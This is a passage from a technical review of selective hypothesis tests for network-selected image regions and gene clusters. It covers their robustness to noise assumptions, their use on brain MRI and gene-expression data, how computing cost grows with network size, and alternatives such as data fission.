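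Power in the image studies also depends on how well the network finds the object. Duy and colleagues count only images in which the network detected something, so the reported power could be high even if the network missed most objects. A marked region may also leave out part of the bright patch or include pixels around it. If the network marks 50 pixels and 25 of them belong to a patch with brightness 3, the average signal in the region is only 1.5. If the region misses the patch altogether, the null hypothesis of the reference comparison is true and a rejection is a false positive. The ranking of the tests is therefore more useful than the power of any one test, which could be quite different with another network.

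### Noise that breaks the assumptions

The experiments so far used normal noise, as the test assumes. Duy and colleagues also tried three other noise distributions: Laplace, which has heavier tails than the normal, skew-normal, which is lopsided, and t with 20 degrees of freedom. They report that the selective test still controlled the false positive rate at both the 5% and 10% levels.

These departures vary in severity. Excess kurtosis, a common measure of how heavy the tails are, is 0 for a normal distribution, 3 for Laplace noise and only 0.375 for t noise with 20 degrees of freedom, so the t noise is a mild challenge. The skew-normal noise is a harder one because the chosen setting makes it almost as skewed as that family allows.

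Averaging also helps, because the excess kurtosis of an average of m independent pixels is m times smaller than that of a single pixel. For a region of 25 pixels with Laplace noise, it falls from 3 to 0.12. Averaging would help less in very small regions. Duy and colleagues do not say how many images they used for these tests. If they used 120, as in their main experiment, they could easily have missed a moderate excess of false positives.

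The paper on clusters has more mixed results. In an appendix, Mizui and colleagues test several kinds of non-normal noise and report "occasional excursions above α", which they attribute to the test's assumption of normal noise. They conclude that the test is fairly robust in several of these conditions, but that its guarantee does not cover them. The two papers need not conflict. If the appendix used 10,000 trials per setting, as the main experiment did, a true rate of 6% would be more than four standard errors above 5%. With 120 trials, it would be half a standard error above 5% and practically undetectable.

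Both papers also replaced the known variance with an estimate from the data. Duy and colleagues again report good control of the false positive rate, and Mizui and colleagues found rates near 5% for all the table sizes they tried. But the variance is easiest to estimate in pure noise, where every value has the same true mean and the variance can be estimated directly from the spread of the values. With 256 pixels, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 4%. If it is 4% too low, the false positive rate for a region fixed in advance rises only from 5% to about 6%. In a table of 200 samples and 500 features, the error is about 0.2%, which is negligible.

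The noise variance is harder to estimate when the image contains a real object. If 25 of 256 pixels have a true brightness of 3 and the rest 0, the sample variance across all pixels is about 1.8, although the noise variance is 1. The test then assumes too much noise, which usually makes it conservative and reduces its power. An analyst who estimates the variance from a supposedly uniform area, or from other images with less noise, could assume too little noise instead. Simulations on pure noise provide little evidence about either situation.

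Duy and colleagues also tested their three-piece approximations of the sigmoid and tanh functions in a network with 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs. They found that the p-values under the null hypothesis were close to uniform, but they do not specify whether the original or the approximated network selected the region. If it was the approximated one, the theory already guarantees uniform p-values.

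Neither paper checked what happens when noise is correlated between pixels but the test assumes independence. This is a serious gap because averaging removes the error from heavy tails but not the error from correlation. With the correlated noise used by Shiraishi and colleagues, for example, a test at the 5% level that assumed independence would reject about 19% of true null hypotheses when comparing a fixed 5 × 5 block with the same block of a reference image.

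The robustness experiments also leave out noise that grows with brightness, which is common in photographs. All the null images were flat, which does not matter if the assumptions about the noise hold. But if those assumptions fail, a test that works on flat images could still produce too many false positives on images with edges and textures.

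## Evidence from brain images and gene data

Four papers apply the selective test to real data as well as simulated images, because simulated images have no anatomy and their noise is simpler than that of a real measurement. Three papers use brain scans and one uses gene expression data. All four come from the group that developed the method. A web search for the si4onnx package found no users outside that group, but it was not an exhaustive search for applications of the method.

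### Brain scans with and without tumours

Duy et al. and Miwa et al. both used a collection of brain images that Buda et al. assembled for a 2019 study of lower-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour. It has 939 images with a tumour and 941 without. Miwa et al. trained their network on 889 images with tumours and 841 without, and used another 50 tumour-free images as references. That leaves 50 images of each kind for testing. Duy et al. do not say how they divided the images or how many they tested.

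Duy and colleagues report rejection rates for the selective test and for a permutation test. The permutation test counts how often the region the network picks out in a shuffled copy of the scan differs from the background by at least as much as the region in the original scan.

| Test | False positive rate (no tumour) | Power (tumour) |
|---|---|---|
| selective | 0.057 | 0.683 |
| permutation | 0.640 | not reported |

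The selective test's rejection rate of 0.057 on tumour-free images is compatible with 5%. The standard error would be about 0.007 if all 941 of these images were tested, and about 0.022 if 100 were. The test also separates the two groups well, rejecting about twelve times as often when there is a tumour.

A significant result is still far from a diagnosis. If a clinic used the test on every scan in which the network marks a region, and one in a hundred of these scans contained a tumour, about 89% of the significant results would come from scans without a tumour at the reported rates. The power of 0.683 also includes every rejection in a scan with a tumour, even if the marked region is not where the tumour is. The paper reports no check of whether the marked regions overlap the tumours, though this should have been possible because a segmentation network learns from scans on which experts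 have outlined the tumour.

Miwa and colleagues, who compare each scan with a reference image, report individual p-values instead of rates:

| Null hypothesis | Tumour in the image? | Naive p-value | Selective p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| not specified (opening example) | no | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| not specified (opening example) | yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| mean null | no | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| mean null | yes | 0.00 | 1.92 × 10⁻⁴ |
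| global null | no | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| global null | yes | 0.00 | 1.51 × 10⁻³ |

These examples show the hoped-for pattern, but they were selected as illustrations. With 50 tumour-free images available, even a faulty test that rejected half the time would leave about 25 non-significant results to choose from. Rejection rates for all 100 test images would have been much stronger evidence.

Katsuoka and colleagues add three pairs of MRI scans from BraTS 2023, a public competition in outlining brain tumours. Each pair has one scan with a tumour and one without. The researchers use the same three combinations of network and comparison as in their simulations. In all three tumour-free scans, the naive p-value is small and the selective one is large. The examples show that the software runs on real scans with three kinds of network, but they don't measure error rates.

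### Why a tumour-free scan does not make the null hypothesis true

Miwa and colleagues call the selective p-value of 0.43 in their opening example a "true negative" and the naive p-value of 0.00 a wrong detection. These labels assume that the null hypothesis is true when there is no tumour. But two healthy brains can differ in brightness at the same pixel, for example if one person has a thicker skull or wider fluid-filled cavities, or if their head lies at a slightly different angle in the scanner.

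Small differences of this kind are enough to affect the test result. Suppose a region has 400 pixels, the noise in each has a standard deviation of 1, and the true averages of the two brains differ by 0.2. The standard error of the observed difference is √(2/400) ≈ 0.071, so the true difference is 2.8 standard errors. Even if someone had drawn the region in advance, an ordinary test would correctly reject the null hypothesis in about 81% of cases.

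A naive p-value near zero in a tumour-free scan can therefore arise because the network selected an unusual region or because the two brains really differ there. If the brains do differ, the selective test, with its p-value of 0.43, failed to detect a real difference. One way to separate the two causes would be to take the region marked in one scan and compare two other tumour-free scans at the same pixels, so that the choice of region is independent of the data being tested. If the naive p-values were still close to zero, selection could not be the reason. None of the three papers reports this check.

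The background comparison has the same problem. If the network marks a patch of brain tissue, the rest of the image may include the dark area around the head. In that case, the null hypothesis is false whether or not there is a tumour. The si4onnx package lets the user exclude such areas with a mask, but Katsuoka and colleagues do not say whether they used one for the BraTS scans.

This changes how to interpret Duy and colleagues' rate of 0.057. In a simulation, a rate near 5% confirms that the test is valid. In scans where many null hypotheses are probably false, a valid test with good power should reject more often than that. Preparing the images may have removed most of the ordinary differences in brightness, or the test may have had little power to detect them. The permutation test's rate of 64% is also ambiguous, because its null hypothesis is that the pixels are arranged at random,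 which is never true of a brain image.

The tumour-free images may not come from healthy people. Miwa and colleagues describe the reference as the brain of a healthy person, but a collection made for a study of gliomas may contain only patients. Its tumour-free images would then be slices that miss the tumour. The same could be true of BraTS, a collection for tumour segmentation.

The method could be tested on real anatomy and noise using pairs of scans for which the null hypothesis is true. If a person lies still and the scanner takes the same picture twice, both images have the same signal and differ only in noise. An analyst could use one as the reference for the other, let the network mark a region, and count how often the test rejects the null hypothesis over many such pairs.

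### What counts as noise in a scan

To estimate the noise covariance from other images, the analyst first has to decide what counts as noise.

If the noise is only the scanner's measurement error, the signal is one person's anatomy. Repeated scans of that person would give a good estimate of the noise, but the null hypothesis of the reference comparison would be false for almost any two people. If the noise also includes the differences between healthy people, the signal is the average healthy brain. A healthy scan then satisfies the null hypothesis, and the test is closer to what a doctor wants to know.

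But the second definition makes the covariance much harder to estimate. Anatomy varies over whole areas, so the noise is strongly correlated between pixels. The covariance matrix of a 64 × 64 image has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A direct estimate from 841 scans would give zero variance in more than three quarters of the orthogonal directions, so the analyst would need further assumptions about the matrix's structure. Anatomical variation would also have to be Gaussian. And images of one patient could not appear in both the training and the test set, because their shared anatomy would make the two sets dependent.

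Miwa and colleagues assume independent noise with the same variance in every pixel, which suits measurement error better than anatomy. Neither they nor Duy and colleagues say how they estimated the noise for the brain images. An analyst who computed the spread of brightness across different people's scans and treated the pixels as independent would mix the two definitions of noise. If this made the assumed standard deviation three times that of the scanner's actual noise, a difference of four true standard errors would be calculated as 1.3, with a p-value of 0.18 for a region fixed in advance. The test would then seem to give sensible results for tumour-free scans because it had lost most of its power to detect ordinary differences.

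### Neuroblastoma samples

Mizui and colleagues apply their test for clusters to two sets of gene-expression data. The first is bulk data from neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, in which each sample is a piece of tissue whose cells are measured together. They took logarithms and kept the 100 genes that varied most. An encoder trained on other samples then compressed each of 100 test samples into eight numbers, and k-means divided these codes into two, three or four clusters. They did this once with low-risk patients only and once with all patients.

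The second dataset measures 1,000 genes in single blood cells, with 1,500 test cells. One analysis used only memory T cells, and the other used three cell types. The table adds up the published counts over all pairs of clusters. Its last column gives the number of rejections expected at the 5% level if every null hypothesis were true.

| Data | Clusters | Tests | Naive | Over-conditioned | Selective | Expected if all nulls are true |
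|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neuroblastoma, low-risk | 2 | 100 | 31 | 3 | 22 | 5 |
| neuroblastoma, low-risk | 3 | 300 | 64 | 0 | 7 | 15 |
| neuroblastoma, low-risk | 4 | 600 | 126 | 0 | 9 | 30 |
| neuroblastoma, all patients | 2 | 100 | 47 | 26 | 47 | 5 |
| neuroblastoma, all patients | 3 | 300 | 145 | 6 | 58 | 15 |
| neuroblastoma, all patients | 4 | 600 | 241 | 30 | 89 | 30 |
| memory T cells | 3 | 3,000 | 1,650 | 37 | 211 | 150 |
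| three cell types | 3 | 3,000 | 1,852 | 1,300 | 1,617 | 150 |

Mizui and colleagues call the analyses descriptive because nobody knows which genes truly differ. They also note that transformed gene counts may not follow the Gaussian model exactly, and they do not correct for testing many genes, several pairs of clusters and several numbers of clusters.

The missing correction matters for the 22 significant genes in the low-risk group. If no gene differed, about five would still be significant by chance. Among the genes the paper discusses individually, the selective p-values in this comparison are 0.003 for FOSB, 0.014 for ERBB3 and 0.001 for NR4A3. None would pass a Bonferroni correction for 100 genes, which requires a p-value of at most 0.0005.

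With three or four clusters in the low-risk group, the selective test rejects less often than expected even if every null hypothesis were true. The over-conditioned test falls further short, with no rejections in 900 tests where about 45 would be expected. The tests share the same samples and many genes vary together, so the counts can differ more from their expected values than they would if the tests were independent. Even so, the absence of any rejections suggests that the noise model does not fit. One possible cause is that Mizui and colleagues divide each gene's values by their standard deviation across the training samples, which includes real differences between patients. If the test then treats all of this variation as measurement noise, it will tend to be conservative.

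With all patients and two clusters, the selective test finds 47 genes, the same number as the naive test. These clusters follow the clinical risk groups fairly closely: one is 73% high-risk and the other 79% low-risk. When clusters are far apart, changing one gene out of 100 rarely moves a sample from one cluster to the other, so the truncation region covers most of the search line and the correction has little effect. If many samples lie near a border, however, a small change is enough to move one of them, which ends the interval. The fall in rejections from two clusters to three may therefore reflect lost power as much as a lack of real differences.

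Some of the results for individual genes make biological sense. When the data include all patients, NTRK1, a gene associated with a good prognosis in neuroblastoma, is significant in all seven comparisons the paper lists for it. It is significant in only three of the seven under the over-conditioned test, which is consistent with that test's lower power in the simulations. But it is also significant in all seven under the naive test, so this example does not show that the correction removes the right genes.

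### Blood cells and correlated genes

For three blood cell types, the clusters closely match the known types, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.899 (1 is perfect agreement, and random clusters score about 0). The selective test rejects in 54% of the comparisons, against 62% for the naive test. Since the cell types have different functions, many of these differences are probably real.

In the memory T cells, which were meant to be a group without clear clusters, the naive test rejects the null hypothesis in 55% of the comparisons and the selective test in 7%. This is the most striking evidence in the paper that the correction matters in practice. But cells of one type still differ in their activity and stage of division, so the label "memory T cell", like the label "tumour-free", does not guarantee that the null hypotheses are true. Some of the selective test's rejections could reflect real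 differences, and the test could have missed others in the remaining 93% of comparisons.

The larger uncertainty is whether the test accounted for correlation between genes. Expression levels of different genes often rise and fall together, but the paper does not report which covariance matrix it used for the real data. If the test assumed independent noise, some of its selective p-values could be as wrong as the naive ones.

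Suppose an encoder responds only to gene A, and k-means splits 100 samples into two halves, one with high and one with low values of A. No gene has true differences between samples, but the noise in genes A and B has a correlation of 0.5. The halves differ by about 1.6 in A, and so by about 0.8 in B, which is four standard errors. A test of B that assumes independence changes only B along the search line, so the clusters never change. The truncation region is then the whole line, and the selective p-value equals the naive one. This test would reject the true null hypothesis about 99% of the time. With the correct covariance matrix, A would move along with B, the clusters would change, and the test would account for the selection.

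This could explain part of the close agreement between the naive and selective tests in the well-separated data, but so could real differences between the clusters. Repeated measurements of the same biological sample would help distinguish these explanations, because they have the same signal and any difference detected between clusters of them would be a false positive.

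## How the computing cost grows with the network

The computation needed for a selective p-value is the number of intervals on the search line multiplied by the computation needed for one auto-conditioning pass. Each pass tracks an intercept and a slope for every unit and takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. The number of intervals is harder to predict. The two-pixel network needed four passes, but a larger network could in principle need millions.

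### The most breakpoints a line can have

With one hidden layer, every pre-activation is affine in z along the whole search line, so it crosses zero at most once. A layer of h units therefore creates at most h breakpoints, which divide the line into at most h + 1 intervals. Within each interval, a pixel's saliency crosses the threshold τ at most once. With n pixels, these crossings add at most n(h + 1) breakpoints, although most pixels will cross the threshold rarely or never.

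In deeper layers a unit can switch more than once, because its input bends wherever an earlier unit switches. For example, suppose a second-layer unit has the pre-activation

ReLU(z + 1) − 2·ReLU(z) + ReLU(z − 1) − 0.5.

This rises from −0.5 at z = −1 to 0.5 at z = 0, then falls back to −0.5 at z = 1. The unit switches on at z = −0.5 and off again at z = 0.5.

If the first layer has h₁ units, a second-layer pre-activation consists of up to h₁ + 1 straight pieces and can cross zero once on each. The h₂ units of the second layer can therefore cut each of the existing intervals into h₂ + 1 parts. The same reasoning applies to every later layer, so a network with L hidden layers has at most

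(h₁ + 1)(h₂ + 1) ⋯ (h_L + 1)

intervals before the threshold is taken into account. For three layers of 100 units this is about a million, and for five layers about ten billion.

Some networks do reach exponential growth. Take the function

g(u) = 2·ReLU(u) − 4·ReLU(u − 0.5),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as u goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into a second copy gives two peaks instead of one, a third copy gives four, and each further copy doubles the number again. Twenty copies contain only 40 ReLU units but produce 2²⁰ ≈ 1 million straight pieces between 0 and 1.

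This growth depends on the exact size of the weights. If we halve both weights in g, its peak drops to 0.5. The second unit of the next copy switches on only for inputs above 0.5, so it stays off, and the output has two pieces however many copies we add.

### The number to expect

Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that typical networks behave more like the second case. For a network with random starting weights and constants, the average number of pieces along a line grows in proportion to the total number of units. The proof assumes that the constants are not concentrated too closely around any value and that the units' outputs do not change too steeply with the input.

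A short calculation shows why these conditions matter. Along a segment of the line, a unit's pre-activation can be written as g(z) + d, where d is the unit's constant, so the unit switches whenever g(z) passes −d. If g travels a total distance V up and down over the segment, and d is random, independent of g, and has a probability density of at most δ, then the expected number of switches is at most δV. For a standard normal d, δ is about 0.4, so a pre-activation that travels a distance of 5 causes at most two switches on average. Adding up over H units gives a bound proportional to H, unless V grows with depth. In the doubling example, V doubles with every copy, which causes the exponential growth.

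Training changes the weights, so the theorem does not cover trained networks. Hanin and Rolnick's experiments suggest that the number of regions stays far below exponential after training too. Katsuoka and colleagues argue that although the number of polyhedra grows exponentially with a network's depth and width, the practical cost of si4onnx does not necessarily grow exponentially.

Duy and colleagues counted the intervals that their search encountered in simulated images and describe the number as "almost linearly increasing in practice". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their network always had the same four filters and only the image size varied, from 16 to 1,024 pixels. With a single hidden convolution, each hidden number is affine in z along the whole line, and each output depends on a small patch of the image. The number of breakpoints per pixel therefore has a fixed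 upper limit, and the total can grow at most linearly with the number of pixels. The experiment does not show how the number of intervals changes as the network gets deeper.

The geometry of the search line also keeps the number down. When the noise is independent with standard deviation σ in each pixel, moving z by one standard deviation of the test statistic moves the image by a Euclidean distance of exactly σ, whatever region the network picks. A search from −20 to 20 standard deviations therefore covers a distance of 40σ in an image of any size. If the network marks half the pixels in an image of n pixels, each pixel changes by 40σ/√n in total, which is 2.5σ for 256 pixels but only about 0.6σ for 4,096. A smaller share of the units near the input should therefore switch during the search in a larger image.

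If we ignore this effect and assume that the number of breakpoints is proportional to the number of units, we can estimate how the total computation grows. Doubling the width and height of an image quadruples both the number of units in a convolutional network and the computation for each pass, so the test takes 16 times as much computation. In a fully connected network, doubling the width of every layer doubles the number of units and roughly quadruples the number of weights, so the test takes about eight times as much computation. Doubling the depth makes it take about four times as much.

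### Reusing work between intervals

At a typical breakpoint only one unit switches, and nothing changes in the layers before it, so a fresh pass through the whole network repeats a lot of computation.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) avoid this repetition in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds the same breakpoints as auto-conditioning but processes the whole line segment one layer at a time. It cuts the segment wherever a first-layer unit switches, passes the pieces to the second layer, cuts them again there, and so on. The early layers therefore process only a few pieces. If every layer takes the same amount of computation and adds the same number of breakpoints, this saves about half the work in a deep network.

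Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine to map the decisions of an aircraft collision-avoidance network with six hidden layers of 50 units, and to compute integrated gradients exactly for convolutional classifiers of 32 × 32 colour images. Although they did not develop it for hypothesis tests, a selective test could use it to find the truncation region. However, the program cannot stop halfway, because the marked region is unknown for every piece until the last layer is finished. Cutting the line into short stretches and running ExactLine on each would avoid most of this problem.

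The si4onnx package saves work by reusing earlier interval calculations. The clustering test of Mizui and colleagues could also avoid some work. Its encoder processes each sample separately, so when a unit switches for one sample, the formulas for the other samples' codes stay the same. The published algorithm still runs the encoder on the whole table at every step, but a program could update only the sample that changed and then rerun k-means.

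### Stopping before the end of the line

The p-value bounds in *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* also let a program save time by searching less of the line.

Their derivation divides the line into a searched part and an unsearched part. Within the searched part, let r_out be the null probability of the z values at least as far from zero as z_obs where the network marks M, and let r_in be the null probability of those closer to zero. Let u_out and u_in be the corresponding probabilities for the unsearched part, where nobody yet knows what the network marks.

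The p-value is the outer probability of the truncation region divided by its total probability. It is smallest if the network marks M at every unsearched point closer to zero than z_obs and at no unsearched point farther out. It is largest in the opposite case. Hence

r_out / (r_out + r_in + u_in) ≤ p ≤ (r_out + u_out) / (r_out + u_out + r_in).

In the two-pixel example, with z_obs = 2.4, suppose the network has one more hidden unit, which switches at z = −2 but has no effect on the saliency. A search that starts at the observed value and works downwards then takes five passes:

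| Pass | Interval found | Network marks only pixel 1? | Lower limit on p | Upper limit on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z ≥ 1 | yes | 0.008 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | no | 0.013 | 0.098 |
| 3 | −0.5 to 0 | no | 0.018 | 0.098 |
| 4 | −2 to −0.5 | yes | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| 5 | z ≤ −2 | yes | 0.035 | 0.035 |

After the fourth pass, the program has searched everything from −2 upwards. The probabilities found so far are r_out = 0.0082 and r_in = 0.4362, and the unsearched ones are u_out = 0.0082 and u_in = 0.0146. The p-value therefore lies between 0.0082/0.4590 = 0.018 and 0.0164/0.4526 = 0.036. The test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level whatever the network marks below −2, so the fifth pass is unnecessary.

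An analyst who wants only a decision can stop and reject as soon as the upper limit falls below α, or stop without rejecting as soon as the lower limit rises above α. (The main text of *Bounded P-values* swaps these two rules, but a footnote has them right.) An analyst who wants the p-value itself can stop when the two limits are close enough. If the program runs out of time, the upper limit can serve as a valid p-value, because it is never smaller than the true one. Earlier tests for changepoints and k-means clusters used a special case of this idea, in which the program searches a long stretch and counts everything beyond it as part of the truncation region.

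The limits on the p-value differ by at most the unsearched probability divided by the probability of the part of the truncation region found so far. If the found part has a probability of 0.5, searching from −3.5 to 3.5 standard deviations determines the p-value to within 0.001. That is about a sixth of the usual range from −20 to 20.

A strong effect can make the decision even faster. Suppose the observed value is 8 standard deviations from zero and the first pass finds an interval from 5 to 9. Values at least 8 standard deviations from zero have a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, while values from 5 to 8 have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The upper limit on the p-value is therefore already below 10⁻⁸. Even an interval that started at 7.5 would be enough to reject at the 5% level. Decisions are slowest when the p-value is close to α.

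The order of the search matters too. *Bounded P-values* compares three rules for choosing the next point:

- the unsearched point closest to the observed value, where the network is more likely to mark the same region
- the unsearched point with the highest null probability density, which for a normal statistic is the one closest to zero
- whichever end of the searched stretch around the observed value has the higher density

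The last rule worked best when the aim was a precise p-value. No rule was clearly best when the aim was only a decision.

The paper tests early stopping on regions from CAM in simulated images of 64 to 4,096 pixels, and on feature selection in regression. The program stopped when it reached a precision of 0.1 or 1 percentage points, or when it could decide the test at the 1% or 5% level. All four versions were faster than the full search in every setting, and stopping at a decision greatly reduced the number of passes, especially when the signal was strong. Power was the same as with the full search, except for a slight loss at the coarser precision. Early stopping also needed far fewer passes on 250 brain scans with tumours and 250 without. The paper shows the savings in graphs and doesn't give a typical ratio.

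The same partial search also bounds both ends of a selective confidence interval, because the probability of a value at or below the observed one always falls as the assumed mean rises, whatever the truncation region. For χ tests, *Bounded P-values* mentions only conservative selective confidence intervals, which rely on a stronger null hypothesis and have similar bounds.

### The largest published cases

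The table lists the largest simulated or real data to which each study applied a test.

| Study | Data in one test | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Katsuoka and colleagues, simulation | image of 256 pixels | variational autoencoder, U-Net and CAM classifier |
| Duy and colleagues, simulation | image of 1,024 pixels | segmentation network with one hidden convolution of four filters |
| Miwa and colleagues, and *Bounded P-values*, simulation | image of 4,096 pixels | convolutional classifier with CAM |
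| Shiraishi and colleagues, simulation | image of 4,096 pixels | four sizes of vision transformer (approximate search) |
| Mizui and colleagues, simulation | 200 samples with 1,000 features | encoder with layers of 512, 256 and 128 units |
| Mizui and colleagues, blood cells | 1,500 cells with 1,000 genes | encoder with layers of 512, 128 and 64 units |

The blood-cell test has more ReLU units than any other exact test. The encoder's last layer has no ReLU, so there are 640 units for each cell and 960,000 for the whole table. The encoder is small, with about 590,000 weights.

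Running times are reported less often than sizes. *Bounded P-values* plots them for its experiments on an Intel Xeon processor. Neither Mizui and colleagues nor Katsuoka and colleagues give any, and both groups list faster computation as future work. The blood-cell analyses allow a rough estimate, since they consist of 6,000 tests, each with its own search line. At an hour per test, a single machine would have needed 250 days, so each test probably took minutes at most, unless the researchers used many machines.

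A rough calculation supports this. If the noise is independent, the search changes only one gene's value, and only in the cells of the two compared clusters. Suppose each cluster has 500 cells and the observed difference is three standard deviations. The program then searches a range of 26 standard deviations, over which the gene's value in each of those cells shifts by about 0.8 standard deviations of the noise. With random weights, that would switch less than 1% of the units in those cells, giving around 5,000 breakpoints. A pass through the encoder takes about 1.8 billion multiplications, so the whole search takes about nine trillion, which an ordinary processor can do in minutes. Trained weights could give a different number of breakpoints, and k-means adds more.

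### What limits larger networks

All these networks are tiny by current standards. ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, has about 25 million weights, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion.

The exact method supports every layer in ResNet-50. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the network has about 9.6 million ReLU units, and one run takes about 4 billion multiplications. If every unit contributed one breakpoint, a full search would need about 8 × 10¹⁶ multiplications. A graphics processor that sustains 10¹³ multiplications per second would take about two hours to compute one p-value. Early stopping could shorten this, and several processors could each search a part of the line. Storing two 64-bit numbers for each unit takes only about 150 megabytes, so memory is not an obstacle.

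Numerical precision would become a problem sooner. 9.6 million breakpoints spread over 40 standard deviations would be about 4 × 10⁻⁶ standard deviations apart on average. If they were scattered at random, about a fifth of the intervals would be shorter than a step of 10⁻⁶ standard deviations, so the program could skip them. Rounding errors are a larger problem. Suppose a pre-activation changes by 0.01 per standard deviation of the test statistic and has a rounding error of 10⁻⁶, which is realistic in 32-bit arithmetic. Its computed breakpoint is then off by 10⁻⁴ standard deviations, or about 24 times the average interval. The program would need 64-bit arithmetic, which is much slower on many graphics processors.

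Such errors may matter little for CAM, because a unit's output is close to zero near its breakpoint. Misplacing the breakpoint slightly barely changes the saliency map and will rarely change the region. Gradient-based maps can jump at a breakpoint, so the order of the breakpoints matters more for them.

For transformers, the obstacle is attention rather than the number of units, so a test has to use something like the adaptive grid of Shiraishi and colleagues. The computation this grid requires does not depend directly on how many units the network has. For an observed value of two standard deviations, their search covers 24 standard deviations in steps of between 0.0001 and 0.2, so it uses between 120 and 240,000 grid points. Even the maximum is a fortieth of the 9.6 million breakpoints in the ResNet-50 example. A grid could therefore also require less computation for a very large ReLU network,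 but the p-value would no longer be guaranteed to be exact.

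## Other valid tests and the questions they answer

The exact test requires a noise model, a piecewise affine network and a pass through the network for every breakpoint, so an analyst with a large transformer needs an alternative. Shen and colleagues sort the methods for testing data-driven hypotheses into simultaneous inference, data splitting and conditioning. All three have versions that need only the network's output.

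### Correcting for every possible region

Simultaneous inference makes a test valid for all regions at once, so the test remains valid however the network chose the region. The Bonferroni correction is the simplest version. Katsuoka and colleagues call it excessively conservative because it corrects for all 2ⁿ possible regions. In the simulations, it had far less power than the selective test.

Part of this loss is avoidable, because the Bonferroni correction ignores how much the regions overlap. In a noise image, the region that differs most from its background, measured in standard errors, always consists of the k brightest or k darkest pixels for some k, so a program can find it by sorting the pixels. With 256 pixels, the largest difference is typically about 12.8 standard errors and exceeds about 13.8 in only 5% of noise images. A cutoff of 13.8 is therefore valid for any network and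 any way of choosing the region, while Bonferroni requires 18.8. The bright patches in the si4onnx simulation differ from the background by about 14 standard errors, so the lower cutoff would detect more than half of them if the network marked them exactly.

Simultaneous methods also give a weaker guarantee than the selective test. They limit the error rate over all images together, but not among the images for which the network marks a particular region. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated several candidates of which only one had a real effect, picked the one with the largest measurement, and computed a 90% Bonferroni interval for it. The intervals covered the true value in 98% of all data sets, but in only 81% of those where noise led to picking a candidate with no real effect. Neufeld and colleagues therefore consider the conditional guarantee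 more useful, though they accept that others may disagree.

### Why shuffling the pixels does not reproduce the null hypothesis

The permutation test compares the region the network marks in the original image with the regions it marks in shuffled copies. This is valid for pure independent noise, because every order of the pixels is equally likely. A test that keeps the original region and shuffles only the brightness values would be invalid even on noise, because only the original values influenced the choice of region.

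The null hypothesis, however, is only that two averages are equal, not that the pixels are in random order. Suppose a 16 × 16 image consists of 16 blocks of 4 × 4 pixels. The true brightness is 0 everywhere, and the noise is the same throughout each block and independent between blocks. If the network marks every block that is brighter than the image average, the marked and unmarked blocks differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. In a shuffled copy, each block contains pixels from all over the image, so the block averages are much closer together and the difference is about 0.4. The permutation test therefore rejects almost every time, although the null hypothesis is true. Smooth anatomy has a similar effect, which helps explain why Duy and colleagues' permutation test rejected in 64% of tumour-free scans.

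Shuffling can also hide a real effect. Katsuoka and colleagues point out that a few very bright pixels remain in the shuffled copies, where the network may mark them again. If one pixel has brightness 10 and the network marks everything above 5, every shuffled copy gives the same difference as the original, so the p-value is 1.

### Making two images out of one

If the noise is Gaussian with a known covariance matrix, as the exact test already assumes, we can split the data from a single image by splitting every pixel into two parts. Katsuoka and colleagues also rule out data splitting because the test concerns a single image, but their objection applies to the usual kind, which uses some observations to choose a hypothesis and the others to test it. If the network uses a pixel to choose the region, that pixel can't be used for the test, and the remaining pixels have different signals.

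Leiner, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Data fission*, describe how. Draw an artificial noise image W from N(0, Σ), independent of X, choose a number γ > 0, and compute

U = X + γW and V = X − W/γ.

Both images have the same signal s as the original. Their covariance is

Cov(U, V) = Var(X) − γ · (1/γ) · Var(W) = Σ − Σ = 0,

since the terms with both X and W vanish. U and V are jointly Gaussian, so they are independent. The analyst runs the network on U to choose the region, then tests that region with V. No correction for selection is necessary because V contains no information about the noise in U. The p-value is the naive one with a larger variance:

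p = 2(1 − Φ(|ηᵀV| / √((1 + 1/γ²) ηᵀΣη))).

Neufeld and colleagues call this data thinning and use "fission" only when the two parts are dependent.

The whole test takes one ordinary run of the network, whereas an exact test on ResNet-50 would take an estimated two hours. It works for transformers and for any selection rule, including selection by a person looking at the picture. The analyst can try five thresholds on U and keep the region that looks best, as long as they don't look at V or X until they have decided. Choosing a threshold this way would invalidate an exact test.

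However, both images are noisier than the original, by a factor of √(1 + γ²) in U and √(1 + 1/γ²) in V. A small γ gives the network a clearer image but weakens the test, and a large γ does the opposite. The table shows the size of this trade-off for the two-pixel network from earlier, with a threshold of 1 and independent noise of variance 1. Pixel 1 has a true brightness of 3 and pixel 2 has a true brightness of 0.

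| Test | Noise in the image used for selection | Network marks only pixel 1 | Test rejects when it does | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact selective | 1 | 82% | 79% | 65% |
| fission, γ = 0.5 | 1.12 | 79% | 27% | 21% |
| fission, γ = 1 | 1.41 | 71% | 56% | 40% |
| fission, γ = 2 | 2.24 | 59% | 77% | 45% |

In this example the exact test is clearly better. The difference would be smaller for a clean photograph, where doubling the noise variance barely changes the network's input. Fission can have more power than the exact test when the truncation region is very short. Its confidence intervals always have the same finite length, which for γ = 1 is √2 times that of an ordinary interval, while the exact method's intervals can have infinite expected length.

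Fission tests the region the network marks in U, which may differ from the region it marks in the original image. Testing the original region with V would not be valid, because X and V share the same noise. The result also depends on the random draw of W. With the observed image (2.4, 0.3) and γ = 1, the network marks only pixel 1 in about 70% of draws. The p-value is 0.18 if the noise added to pixel 1 is 0.5, and 0.04 if it is −0.5. The analyst therefore has to draw W once and keep it.

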